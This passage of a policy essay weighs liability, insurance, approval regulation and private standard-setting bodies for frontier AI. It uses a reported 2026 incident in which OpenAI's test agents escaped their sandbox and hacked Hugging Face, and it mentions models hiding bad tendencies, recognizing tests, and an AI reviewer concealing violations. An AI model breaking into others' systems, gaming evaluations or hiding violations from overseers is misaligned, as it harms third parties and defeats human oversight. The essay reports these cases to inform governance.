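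In a California lawsuit over the July incident, OpenAI therefore couldn't defend itself by arguing that its agents acted on their own. It could still argue that it had no reason to expect an attack on Hugging Face, or that the people who left their login credentials exposed online were partly at fault. AB 316 doesn't make developers strictly liable, and victims still have to prove the rest of their case.

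The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) cited AB 316 when it sued OpenAI in San Francisco on September 29. This appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to CNBC, cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST accuses OpenAI of violating California's anti-hacking and unfair competition laws. It is asking for an injunction, not damages. The court order would forbid OpenAI to access computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit".

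LASST was not a target of the attack, so it also has to show it has standing, the right to bring the case. It argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the incident. That is a much less direct injury than Hugging Face suffered, and a court could dismiss the case without deciding who is responsible for an agent.

An injunction could affect the speed of development more directly than damages would. Tyler Whitmer, LASST's founder, hopes an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, had gone further the day before by asking a court to stop OpenAI from developing its technology for now. If a judge granted such a request, the result would be the kind of speed limit that many supporters of liability hope to avoid.

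### Hacking law requires intent

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986. In *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, Sokhansanj (2026) notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in, and suggests that Congress may need to change it. Prosecutors usually have to show that someone accessed a computer intentionally or knowingly, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face. They can't charge the agents either. According to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), that federal appeals court has taken the view that an AI agent can't violate hacking law, although its user might. The law holds people responsible for ordering a dog to attack someone, but only if they intended the attack.

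Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests a way around the problem. A company that deliberately disabled a model's safeguards while leaving it connected to outside networks might fall under a CFAA provision with a recklessness standard. However, that provision applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and recklessly causes damage, so prosecutors would still need a person who intended the break-in.

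Civil suits under the CFAA have the same difficulty, because victims can sue for their losses only if someone has violated the act. LASST uses California's law instead, and alleges that OpenAI's staff caused the access knowingly or in "willful blindness", meaning that they deliberately avoided knowing about it. OpenAI's earlier warnings make this allegation more plausible. But the staff who decided in June that they didn't need to stop a test may simply have misjudged the alert.

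A criminal case looks unlikely. Calo thinks prosecutors would need to show at least recklessness, which Calo describes as building or prompting the system despite being substantially certain that the crime would occur. FBI Director Kash Patel told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes, according to the Los Angeles Times. That criterion would exclude all the test escapes that AI companies have disclosed. Leopold would amend the law so that executives can go to prison for what their systems do. Johnson (2026) reports in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* that existing law may not offer a clear answer. Lawmakers and legal experts have also discussed using Federal Trade Commission rules or writing new federal laws.

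### Harm larger than the company

Even a perfect liability rule can't make a company pay more than it has. A developer worth $100 billion that causes $10 trillion of harm can pay for at most 1% of it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

Suppose the chance of that harm is 1 in 100,000. The expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected payment is only $1 million. Suppose also that a safety measure would cost $5 million and halve the risk. It would save the public $50 million on average but the developer $500,000, so a developer that cares only about money won't buy it. A company worth $1 trillion would save $5 million on average, just enough to cover the cost of the measure.

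The company also has no financial reason to care how much worse a disaster gets once it is bad enough to cause bankruptcy. Courts may add to the problem. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that judges sometimes limit a company's liability because they think an enormous bill would be unfair. Strict liability doesn't solve this, because it makes developers pay in more cases but can't make them pay more than they own.

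### Weil's punitive damages for near misses

Weil's solution is to charge developers for the risk of a catastrophe when a smaller accident reveals it. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part. Some of them suffer terrible side effects and sue. Ordinary damages would compensate them. But the accident has also shown that the developer built a system that deceives people to reach its goals, and a more cunning system might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control. Weil would have the court add punitive damages, which are payments beyond compensation, to cover the uninsurable risk the developer took.

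In the previous example, a 1 in 100,000 chance of $10 trillion in harm is an expected loss of $100 million. Suppose the same project has a 1 in 20 chance of causing a smaller, related accident. If the developer has to pay an extra $2 billion for each of those accidents, its expected extra payment is also $100 million. A company worth $100 billion can afford $2 billion, so the threat of having to pay is credible.

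In this example, there are 5,000 small accidents for every catastrophe. If they were rarer, each would have to cost more.

| Small accidents per catastrophe | Extra damages for each accident | Share of a $100 billion company |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | $2 billion | 2% |
| 1,000 | $10 billion | 10% |
| 100 | $100 billion | 100% |
| 10 | $1 trillion | 1,000% |

Weil acknowledges that if there were only about 10 warning accidents for each catastrophe, punitive damages probably wouldn't deter the most extreme risks, and governments might need to require approval in advance.

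The harder problem is estimating these odds. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, the extra damages would be $20 billion instead of $2 billion. Experts disagree about the risks of AI by much more than a factor of ten, and each side in a lawsuit could hire some of them. Weil wants safety researchers to develop better methods for estimating such risks. Until they do, juries would again have to judge cutting-edge research, which Porcaro hoped strict liability would spare them.

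American courts would also be reluctant to award such sums. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer wouldn't owe any unless the law changed. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. An extra $2 billion for an accident that caused $10 million of damage would be 200 times the compensatory damages. In Philip Morris v. Williams (2007), the court ruled that a jury can't punish a company for harming people who aren't part of the case, although it may consider the risk to them when judging how bad the conduct was. Almost everyone an AI catastrophe would hurt would be outside the case. A legislature might do better to set a fine based on the risk, but then a government agency would probably have to estimate the odds.

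A developer could also reduce the punitive damages it owes by making small accidents rarer through training that hides a model's bad tendencies. The risk of catastrophe would then stay the same or grow. Punitive damages also require someone to bring a case. The July incident looks like a good example of a near miss, but the main victim decided not to sue.

### Compulsory insurance

A government could also require each developer to buy liability insurance before it trains or deploys a powerful model. Victims could then collect from the insurer even if the developer went bankrupt. The premium would make the developer pay for risk in advance, and a company that took better precautions should pay a lower one. Weil proposes that regulators set the required coverage by estimating the most harm a system is likely to cause. Insurers would need similar evaluations to set premiums and decide which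 models to cover.

Insurance would help most with accidents that are large but not catastrophic. If the $100 billion developer bought another $50 billion of coverage, it and its insurer could pay for only 1.5% of a $10 trillion disaster, up from the 1% the developer could pay alone. This is why Weil wants to combine insurance with punitive damages. An insurer might also refuse to cover a model, so the developer would need the insurer's consent to go ahead, much as it would need a regulator's under an approval rule.

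Nuclear power offers a precedent, but Weil doesn't want to copy it. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes it easier for victims of a nuclear accident to get paid but caps how much plant operators owe. Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if liability is mainly meant to compensate victims. If it is mainly meant to prevent catastrophes, a cap removes the developer's reason to worry about the worst ones.

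### An economic model of testing and liability

Economists have studied how liability and advance testing might work together. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) models a single developer that chooses how novel to make an AI algorithm. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict. The developer sets a price that captures all of the benefit, but it suffers only one person's share of the harm. It therefore releases the algorithm whenever the total benefit exceeds its own share of the harm, even if the harm to everyone exceeds the benefit.

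Suppose an algorithm has a total benefit of 100 and there are 100 people, including the developer. There is a 50% chance that the algorithm is harmless and a 50% chance that it harms each person by 10, for a total of 1,000. The expected harm is 500, so society would want a test first. The developer compares the benefit of 100 with its own expected loss of 5 and releases the algorithm immediately.

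If the developer had to pay for all the harm to others, it would face the full 500 and run the test. But suppose it can't be made to pay more than the 100 it earns. Its expected payment is then 50, plus its own loss of 5. The total of 55 is still less than 100, so it releases the algorithm untested.

Now suppose the government requires a test on a small group of people. If the test shows that the algorithm is harmful, the developer knows that it would lose everything it earned and suffer the harm as well, so it keeps the algorithm off the market. Once the harm is known, even limited liability is enough. The model gives these results for the different policies:

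| Policy | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Approval required for release, no liability | The developer makes its algorithms too novel, because it doesn't pay for the harm that approved ones still cause. |
| Unlimited liability alone | The developer makes the best choices for society. |
| Liability limited to revenue | The developer takes too much risk before the harm is known. |
| Compulsory testing and limited liability | The result is the best possible whenever a test is worthwhile. A needless test delays safe algorithms slightly. |

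Guerreiro and colleagues also find that a limit on novelty is enough to produce the best result if nobody can test an algorithm before release or withdraw it afterward. This may give supporters of pacing some encouragement, since many of them doubt that anyone can yet test powerful models reliably. Once useful tests exist, however, the limit alone is no longer enough.

The case for combining testing with liability depends on generous assumptions. It assumes that the test reveals all the harm and involves so few people that it does almost no damage itself. It also assumes that there is only one developer, so nobody is racing to release first, and that courts measure the harm exactly and always collect. In July 2026, by contrast, the test caused the damage, and an AI model that can tell when it is being tested may not reveal how it would behave elsewhere. The theoretical model is still useful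 because it explains why neither policy is enough alone. Testing gives the developer information about the harm, while liability gives it a reason to act on that information. Guerreiro and colleagues themselves warn that measuring the harm would require regulators to invest heavily in expertise and computing power.

### Why liability isn't enough

Liability can't deal with a catastrophe that leaves no one to sue or no court to hear the case. Biilmann's natural pacing assumes that smaller accidents will come first and companies will learn from them. Recent incidents support this so far. But a model that hides its intentions, like the cunning system in Weil's argument, might cause few small accidents before a large one.

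Courts are also slow. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that a final judgment can take several years or even decades, and that most viable claims settle before then, which leaves few rulings for other companies to learn from. A company might train many generations of models before a court decides whether it was careless with the first. The prospect of a long and expensive lawsuit can still make a company more careful, but the company won't know which precautions a court will expect.

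Victims may never find out that an AI system harmed them, or whose system it was. When Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion into its systems, it didn't know where the attack had come from. According to Mondaq, Anthropic reviewed its own tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found that its models had broken into three organizations, two of which had not noticed. The developers knew more about these break-ins than the victims did, and neither company would have faced a lawsuit if it had kept quiet. Harsher liability would give developers more reason to stay silent, especially if admitting to a near miss could cost $2 billion. A law that relies on liability therefore also needs a duty to report incidents, with penalties for hiding them.

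Other kinds of harm don't lead to lawsuits. In Weil's example, a developer publishes information about its model, which helps competitors catch up and pushes the leading companies to rush. If one of those companies then causes an accident, the victims can't realistically sue the developer that started the rush. Election interference is also hard to address through lawsuits, because no individual voter has a clear claim for damages. Weil also expects companies to underinvest in safety research even under strict liability, because much of the benefit goes to others, and suggests prizes and subsidies to encourage it.

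Despite these problems, van der Merwe and colleagues think liability would be useful alongside regulation. It can fill the gap until Congress acts, and it gives companies another reason to obey safety rules, because breaking them is strong evidence of negligence. Courts can also judge precautions that no regulator thought to require. But if they had to choose one, van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation.

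Some critics want to restrict state liability law in the meantime. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, favors a federal moratorium. He argues that differing state rules would burden small developers and that judges lack the expertise to apply them consistently. A post from LawAI responds that Frazier underestimates the limits of federal regulation and the advantages of liability. According to the Los Angeles Times, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and that he opposed it.

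Amodei wants regulation to add to existing liability law. In the passage that thezvi quotes, he disagrees with people who think liability alone can ensure safety. He would not let compliance shield a company from lawsuits, which conflicts with proposals to give certified companies a safe harbor that protects them from some liability. But he wants companies to pay only when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Under that rule, a developer that took every accepted precaution would owe nothing for harm from an experiment that was too dangerous to run, so regulators would have to stop the experiment beforehand.

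## Requiring a regulator's approval before training or experiments

Liability can deter a developer only if victims could sue and the developer could pay. Requiring approval in advance is meant for harm so large or permanent that no payment could make up for it.

Governments have often waited for a disaster before creating a regulator. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, point out that the United States created the Federal Aviation Administration in response to a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon, the deadliest air accident up to then. They argue that regulating AI only after a disaster may be too late, because people might never regain control of a system more intelligent than they are.

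Approval also has to come early enough. A drug that fails its trials is unlikely to hurt anyone if it stays on the shelf. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) note that an unreleased AI model is less safe because someone could steal it, and they ask whether developers should need approval for large training runs as well as for finished products. The July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems during a test, is a stronger reason to consider requiring approval before release.

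### Compulsory tests and a veto

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests before taking the next step, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether it may proceed. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) process for approving drugs. A company first tests a new drug for toxicity in animals and then in healthy people. It then runs trials in patients to measure how safe the drug is and how well it works. The company can sell the drug only if the FDA approves it after these trials. After approval, the agency can still demand more trials or take the drug off the market.

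Many rules include only the tests or only the veto. A 2023 executive order, since revoked, required AI developers to report certain test results but didn't make release depend on them. A license that a company can get by filling in forms keeps some competitors out but produces no evidence about safety. Carpenter and Ezell argue that tests and a veto reinforce each other. Companies run trials the way the FDA wants because they need its approval, and the trials give the FDA evidence on which to base its decision. The agency usually wants more evidence than a company would collect on its own. A drug company also has a reason to behave well because it will need approval for its next drug. AI developers release new models every few months, so they would need the regulator's trust even more often.

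The main drawback is delay. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and he called for reforms to shorten that time. An AI model held for approval for even one year would be obsolete before anyone could use it. An AI regulator would have to decide within days or weeks, so it would need tests that are both quick and reliable.

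### How AI differs from medicine

Drug approval depends on conditions that AI only partly meets, such as a clearly defined product. Every pill of a drug contains the same molecule, so results from thousands of patients all apply to the same product. But developers and their customers keep changing AI models by training them further or connecting them to new tools, so the regulator has to decide which changes require a new approval.

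A law can settle some of this with a threshold. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and counts later modifications toward the total. Anthropic (2026) suggested 10^25 in its Advanced AI Framework, but only for companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Thresholds are fairly easy to check, but they don't account for the setup a model runs in. The public ChatGPT setup, for example, made OpenAI's model much less likely to attack infrastructure. A regulator would therefore have to approve a model together with its safeguards, and decide what happens when a researcher turns them off.

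Drug regulators also know what to measure. They have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can estimate how likely a drug is to cause it. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, regulators can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 1 in 1,000. A developer could run 3,000 tests on an AI model in an afternoon, but the same calculation works only if the tests resemble the situations the model will face later. They might not, because an AI model that recognizes a test might behave better during it, a problem that doesn't arise when measuring liver damage. Ruling out a rarer disaster, with a risk of 1 in 100,000, would take about 300,000 realistic tests for the same confidence.

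Testers may also fail to think of the danger that matters. Carpenter and Ezell compare red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to the stress tests that financial regulators ran before the 2008 crisis. Those tests didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Finally, a regulator has to be able to see what companies are doing. A drug trial is hard to keep secret because it needs patients, doctors and clinics, and an unapproved drug is hard to sell widely because insurers won't pay for it. AI experiments are easier to hide because they need only computers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.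 Large training runs are much easier to detect, and many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers eventually need a large cluster to test their ideas.

This problem is less serious for a rule that applies only to frontier developers, because they are few and well known. The hard part for the regulator would be finding out what they do with their chips, which takes inspectors. US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and no AI regulator has a comparable staff.

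The FDA's record shows why the veto matters. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 of them five years later. They already had permission to sell the drugs while the other studies were unfinished. An AI regulator that lets a developer go ahead on a promise to test later could expect similar results.

Carpenter and Ezell concluded in 2024 that the conditions for approving frontier AI might not exist yet, mainly because testing rules would be hard to enforce and there were no established indicators of catastrophic risk. The lack of indicators looks like the harder problem, because Congress can define the product and pay for inspectors but can't create a reliable test by passing a law. Drug regulation developed slowly. A 1906 law let the government remove drugs from the market, but companies didn't need approval in advance until the 1930s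 and didn't have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could also start with lighter rules and learn from them, but admit that this is risky if the worst harms are hard to reverse.

### The company, the training run, the experiment or internal use

A law could require approval at several points before release, and the regulator would know different things at each of them.

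| What needs approval | What the regulator could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company | Its security, its staff and its record of past incidents | This reveals little about any particular project. |
| A large training run | The size of the run, and plans for security, monitoring and stopping | Nobody knows yet what the model will be able to do. |
| A class of experiments | The tools the model gets, its network access and any safeguards turned off | The plan won't mention flaws that the developer doesn't know about. |
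| Internal deployment | Test results for the trained model | The model may already have done damage in training or testing. |

The FRONTIER Act would forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. To register, the company would only have to list its names, offices, owners and contacts and pay a fee. The government would then know whom to inspect, but it would not make any decision about safety. The fine for not having a statement would be $10,000 a day, or about $3.7 million a year, and the rule would apply only to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years.

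Mark and Scher favor a stricter approach based on nuclear power, where a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate license to operate it. They would require approval both for training a model and for offering it to the public. Before development begins, the developer would have to make a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. But engineers can predict a reactor's behavior from its design much better than AI researchers can predict a model's capabilities. A regulator could reasonably judge the precautions before a training run, but would have to wait for test results to judge the model. It could require the company to stop at set points during the run and report back, much as drug companies do between trial phases.

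Approval of internal deployment comes after most training, so the regulator would have more evidence. The definition of internal deployment would matter, though, because a rule limited to everyday use by staff wouldn't have covered the July tests. Approval for a class of experiments fits those tests most closely, since OpenAI was deliberately testing hacking ability without its usual filters.

### Reviewing research plans

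Scher's paper describes how such a review could work. It lists 28 ways to check that countries are obeying an international agreement to halt AI development, some of which a national regulator could adapt. One is preregistration, in which companies send their research plans to the authorities before starting, and reviewers check them for banned research. A safety regulator would instead ask what the model can do, what it can connect to, which safeguards are off and who will stop the experiment if something goes wrong.

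Scher thinks registration mainly prevents accidental violations. It also makes deliberate ones harder to excuse, because if a company runs a forbidden experiment, either the authorities approved it by mistake or the company avoided the process, which is itself a serious violation. The main difficulty is that nobody can reliably predict where a piece of research will lead.

The closest precedent is the ethics board that reviews research on human subjects, known in the United States as an institutional review board. These boards adjust their review to the risk. Some harmless surveys are exempt, low-risk studies get a faster review, and riskier ones go to the full board. However, ethics boards mostly protect volunteers who know about a study and can refuse to take part. The people at risk from an AI experiment may not know about it. Many boards also belong to the university or hospital that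 does the research. A board inside an AI company would face much more commercial pressure, which is a good reason to put the reviewers outside the company.

Scher expects automated review to be much faster than ethics boards or drug regulators. An AI system could screen a company's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only suspected violations, so that human inspectors wouldn't see trade secrets. Someone would still have to verify that the system had screened everything. The reviewing AI might also miss a disguised violation, or help to hide one. The risk that it helps to hide one is greatest when it is a version of the model it is reviewing, because the two may share the same faults.

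A review of plans alone might not have prevented the July incident. OpenAI meant its agents to work in isolation, so its plan would probably have described an isolated sandbox, and a reviewer would have had little reason to object. Approval would have been more useful if it had lapsed after any serious surprise. Agents took over OpenAI's package service a week before they compromised Hugging Face, and after that takeover OpenAI would have needed a regulator's consent to resume testing.

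### Reviewers' mistakes

Reviewers will let some dangerous experiments through and stop some safe ones. Suppose companies submit 1,000 experiments, of which 5 are dangerous, and reviewers stop 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. They would stop 4 dangerous experiments and about 50 safe ones, and let 1 dangerous experiment through. Although the reviewers would judge about 95% of all the experiments correctly, only about 7% of those they stopped would be dangerous.

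Researchers would soon see the reviewers as a nuisance, but whether the review is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Leaving aside the cost of running it, the review does more good than harm if the benefit of stopping a dangerous experiment is at least 12 times the harm of delaying a safe one. That threshold is easy to meet if the danger is a catastrophe and the delay is two weeks, but harder to meet if the typical dangerous experiment would only crash a few servers.

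Sorting experiments by risk can improve these numbers. Suppose a quick check picks out the 100 riskiest experiments, and these include 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. The regulator reviews those 100 more closely, catching 95% of the dangerous ones but wrongly stopping 10% of the safe ones. For the other 900, an automated check catches half of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 1% of the safe ones.

| Type of review | Dangerous experiments caught, out of 5 | Safe experiments held up |
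|---|---|---|
| Same review for all 1,000 | 4.0 | 50 |
| Same review, but only for the riskiest 100 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Closer review, only for the riskiest 100 | 3.8 | 10 |
| Closer review for the riskiest 100, automated check for the other 900 | 4.3 | 19 |

The decimals are averages over many batches of 1,000. The last option catches more dangerous experiments than the uniform review and holds up fewer than half as many safe ones. It also saves time on experiments that pass, because 900 of them no longer wait for a human reviewer.

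These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The result also depends heavily on the sorting. If the 100 experiments rated riskiest included only 2 of the 5 dangerous ones, the last option would catch 3.4 on average, fewer than the uniform review. Developers that sorted their own experiments would be tempted to put them in the lower group. A regulator could limit this by sorting on facts that are easy to check, such as whether the model has internet access or whether its hacking filters are off. OpenAI's tests in July would have gone into the top group because the hacking filters were off.

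### Amodei's aviation model and Anthropic's draft bill

In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and proposes regulating it roughly as the FAA regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that isn't safe enough. In 2023 and 2024, Amodei favored only transparency rules because he thought the risks were too unclear to write good tests. He adds that the most powerful systems may eventually look more like nuclear materials than airplanes, and would then need stricter rules.

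The comparison with aviation works well in one respect. Mark and Scher explain that the FAA certifies an aircraft's design and then separately approves the manufacture of copies. An AI regulator would need to worry less about manufacturing, because copies of a model's weights are exact. But the FAA also regulates test flights, and a prototype needs its own certificate before it can fly and normally has to stay away from crowded areas. Amodei's essay borrows the approval of finished aircraft without the rules for test flights, although its security requirements would cover some of what happens during development.

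Anthropic published its detailed framework alongside the essay. One of its options would let a government agency act if a developer skipped a required evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator, gave the evaluator too little time or access, or had models in use that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the company, forbid it to deploy more models until it fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Anthropic suggested several possible safeguards against abuse of these powers, such as making the agency sue for these remedies in court, with temporary measures or a faster procedure when the danger was imminent.

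The draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in October, which Politico published on October 16, is narrower. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the Commerce Department couldn't suspend a model itself, even after finding an imminent risk, and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. Court enforcement, which had been one option in June, thus became the only way to stop a model.

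Critics compared the draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, but the two have more in common than the argument suggested.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can suspend a model | The Commerce Secretary | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Size of the danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
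| Must the danger be imminent? | Yes | Yes |
| When a court considers the case | After a final order, which may come up to 45 days after the first one | Before any suspension |
| Can other federal agencies act instead? | No, not because of an imminent catastrophic risk | No |

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary's first order takes effect as soon as the company receives it, and can cover development and internal use as well as release. The company normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent. It can ask for a hearing, but it can't challenge the order in court on anything other than constitutional grounds until the Secretary makes it final. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it.

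The difference in speed may be smaller than it looks, because federal judges can issue emergency orders within a day or so. The standard of proof probably matters more. Under Anthropic's draft, the government would have to persuade a judge that a highly technical danger is real and imminent, perhaps while the developer's experts argue the opposite. Under the FRONTIER Act, the judge would mainly ask whether the Secretary's decision was arbitrary or unlawful. This would make it easier for the Secretary to stop a dangerous model, but also to stop a model for bad reasons.

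In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get approval before foreign nationals could use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reports that the company had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. This may help explain why Anthropic wants a judge involved.

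Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft "pretty reasonable". He said it was more than other frontier companies had done, but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Stanciuc reports that Anthropic then promised to rewrite the part that overrides state laws, calling its wording "not precise enough".

Neither bill sets up approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's sense. Both would let a company sell an AI model that nobody has shown to be either safe or dangerous, because the government would have to show an imminent danger to stop it. Aviation rules would keep an airliner in the same position on the ground. Anthropic's draft is therefore less like aviation regulation than the proposal in Amodei's essay, which would block models that fail to meet high safety standards. The bills probably wouldn't have stopped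 the tests in July either, because the government would have found it hard to argue that the earlier warning signs pointed to $1 billion in damage.

### Free speech and slow rulemaking

A law that required approval for AI development would face lawsuits in the United States, including on First Amendment grounds. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a license before publishing an encryption program. The courts treated his source code as speech because other researchers could read and discuss it, but the appeals court didn't extend this protection to the version that only machines could read. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms researchers write to train a model, but not the weights, which nobody reads. It probably also protects what people write with a model's help.

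Even if courts treated releasing or running a model as speech, Mark and Scher think approval rules could survive as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a licensing procedure with safeguards for the applicant. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court held that such safeguards require a censor to decide quickly and either grant the license or go to court and prove that the film is unprotected. Anthropic's draft would fit this standard well because the government has to go to court first. The FRONTIER Act could be more vulnerable because a company might have to wait up to 45 days before it could ask a court to review the order.

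Restrictions on publishing research are much harder to defend. Some people want the government to classify dangerous AI research, as it has classified nuclear weapons research under the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher consider this a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government would have to show that publication posed a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to public safety. Scher's later catalog includes a review of research results before publication, which would probably face the same objection. A rule about running an experiment is easier to defend, because the government can regulate what an agent does to other people's computers without restricting what researchers tell one another.

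The other legal problem is whether an agency has the authority to require approval. Under the major questions doctrine, courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a new power of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher therefore think approval rules need a new law. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic relied on export control laws, which the government had never used in this way, and Bloomberg Government reports that the order raised questions about whether the government can decide who gets to use an AI system. President Trump's executive order of June 2 avoided the issue by making federal reviews of frontier models voluntary, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* notes. States could pass their own approval laws unless Congress overrides them, but the Center for Strategic and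 International Studies' *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the strictest state bills have failed, while more modest ones that resemble existing industry practice have become law.

Even under a new law, the regulator would have to follow slow procedures. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed rule, collect comments and respond to them before the rule takes effect. The FRONTIER Act gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write its first requirements, and companies may release several new models in that time. Mark and Scher consider these procedural constraints the largest legal obstacle to requiring approval, ahead of the First Amendment. Congress could reduce the problem by writing only the duty to get approval into law and leaving the details of the tests to expert bodies that can revise them more quickly.

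## Standard-setting bodies and licensed private regulators

Congress could require developers to meet safety standards without having civil servants write them. The United States has regulated much of its financial industry this way since 1934. Stockbrokers, for example, have to join the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that writes rules for its members and can fine or expel those who break them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

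Such a body has an advantage in hiring specialists. FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and is almost as large as the SEC's (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). A similar body for AI could pay market wages and borrow the companies' safety researchers, who know a lot about training and testing that outsiders don't. The government, by contrast, has had trouble keeping a director for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that evaluates AI models. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that one director resigned in July after about three months, and that the administration had already replaced its first choice because that person had worked for Anthropic.

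The other advantage is speed. FINRA can make minor rule changes immediately, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes often take a few months. That is quick for a regulator but slow for AI, since Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* warns that a government safety standard could be out of date within months. The power to make minor changes immediately would therefore matter most, because it would let the body replace a test as soon as models learned to recognize it.

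### Three designs

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed regulatory markets, in which developers must hire one of several private regulators that the government has licensed. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, by the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025), would let developers choose whether to join and would give those that do a safe harbor from some lawsuits. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis prefers a single body for the whole industry, modeled on FINRA.

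| Design | Who writes the rules | Who pays | Who can punish | What a company gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory markets | The government sets the results it wants, and private regulators work out how to get them. | Developers | A private regulator can withhold its approval, and the government can cancel that regulator's license. | Permission to deploy its models |
| Ball's framework | Competing private certifiers | Developers that join | A certifier can withdraw a certificate, and the government can cancel the certifier's license. | Protection from lawsuits over other people's misuse |
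| Hassabis's standards body | One body with independent experts on its board | Mostly the industry | Nobody at first. Later, a model that failed its tests couldn't enter the US market. | Prestige at first, and later access to the US market |

Regulatory markets work best when the government can measure results. It could set a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, for example, and cancel the license of any private regulator whose clients exceeded it. Catastrophes are too rare to regulate this way. Suppose the government allows each developer a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careless regulator lets each of its five clients run ten times that risk. Together they would cause a catastrophe only about once every 200 years on average, so the regulator would probably look successful for decades.

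The government would have to judge the private regulators in some other way. Thomas argues that the government would end up developing and running its own tests, which would duplicate the regulators' work. Thomas would instead set rules about what companies must do, because compliance is easier to check. But such rules leave less freedom to find better methods, and that freedom is what makes a market attractive.

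Ball wants competition for a different reason, which is that a single powerful regulator would be an obvious target for every group that wanted to slow AI down or protect its own jobs from it. Ball would let several certifiers try different standards and methods, and give the government little power beyond licensing and investigating them. The closest working example may be the London Stock Exchange's market for smaller companies. A company can list there only if it hires an approved adviser. These advisers compete for clients, check that their clients meet the rules, and report breaches to the exchange.

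Because models change often, certifiers would assess the whole company. The standards could therefore cover research practices and models that the public never sees.

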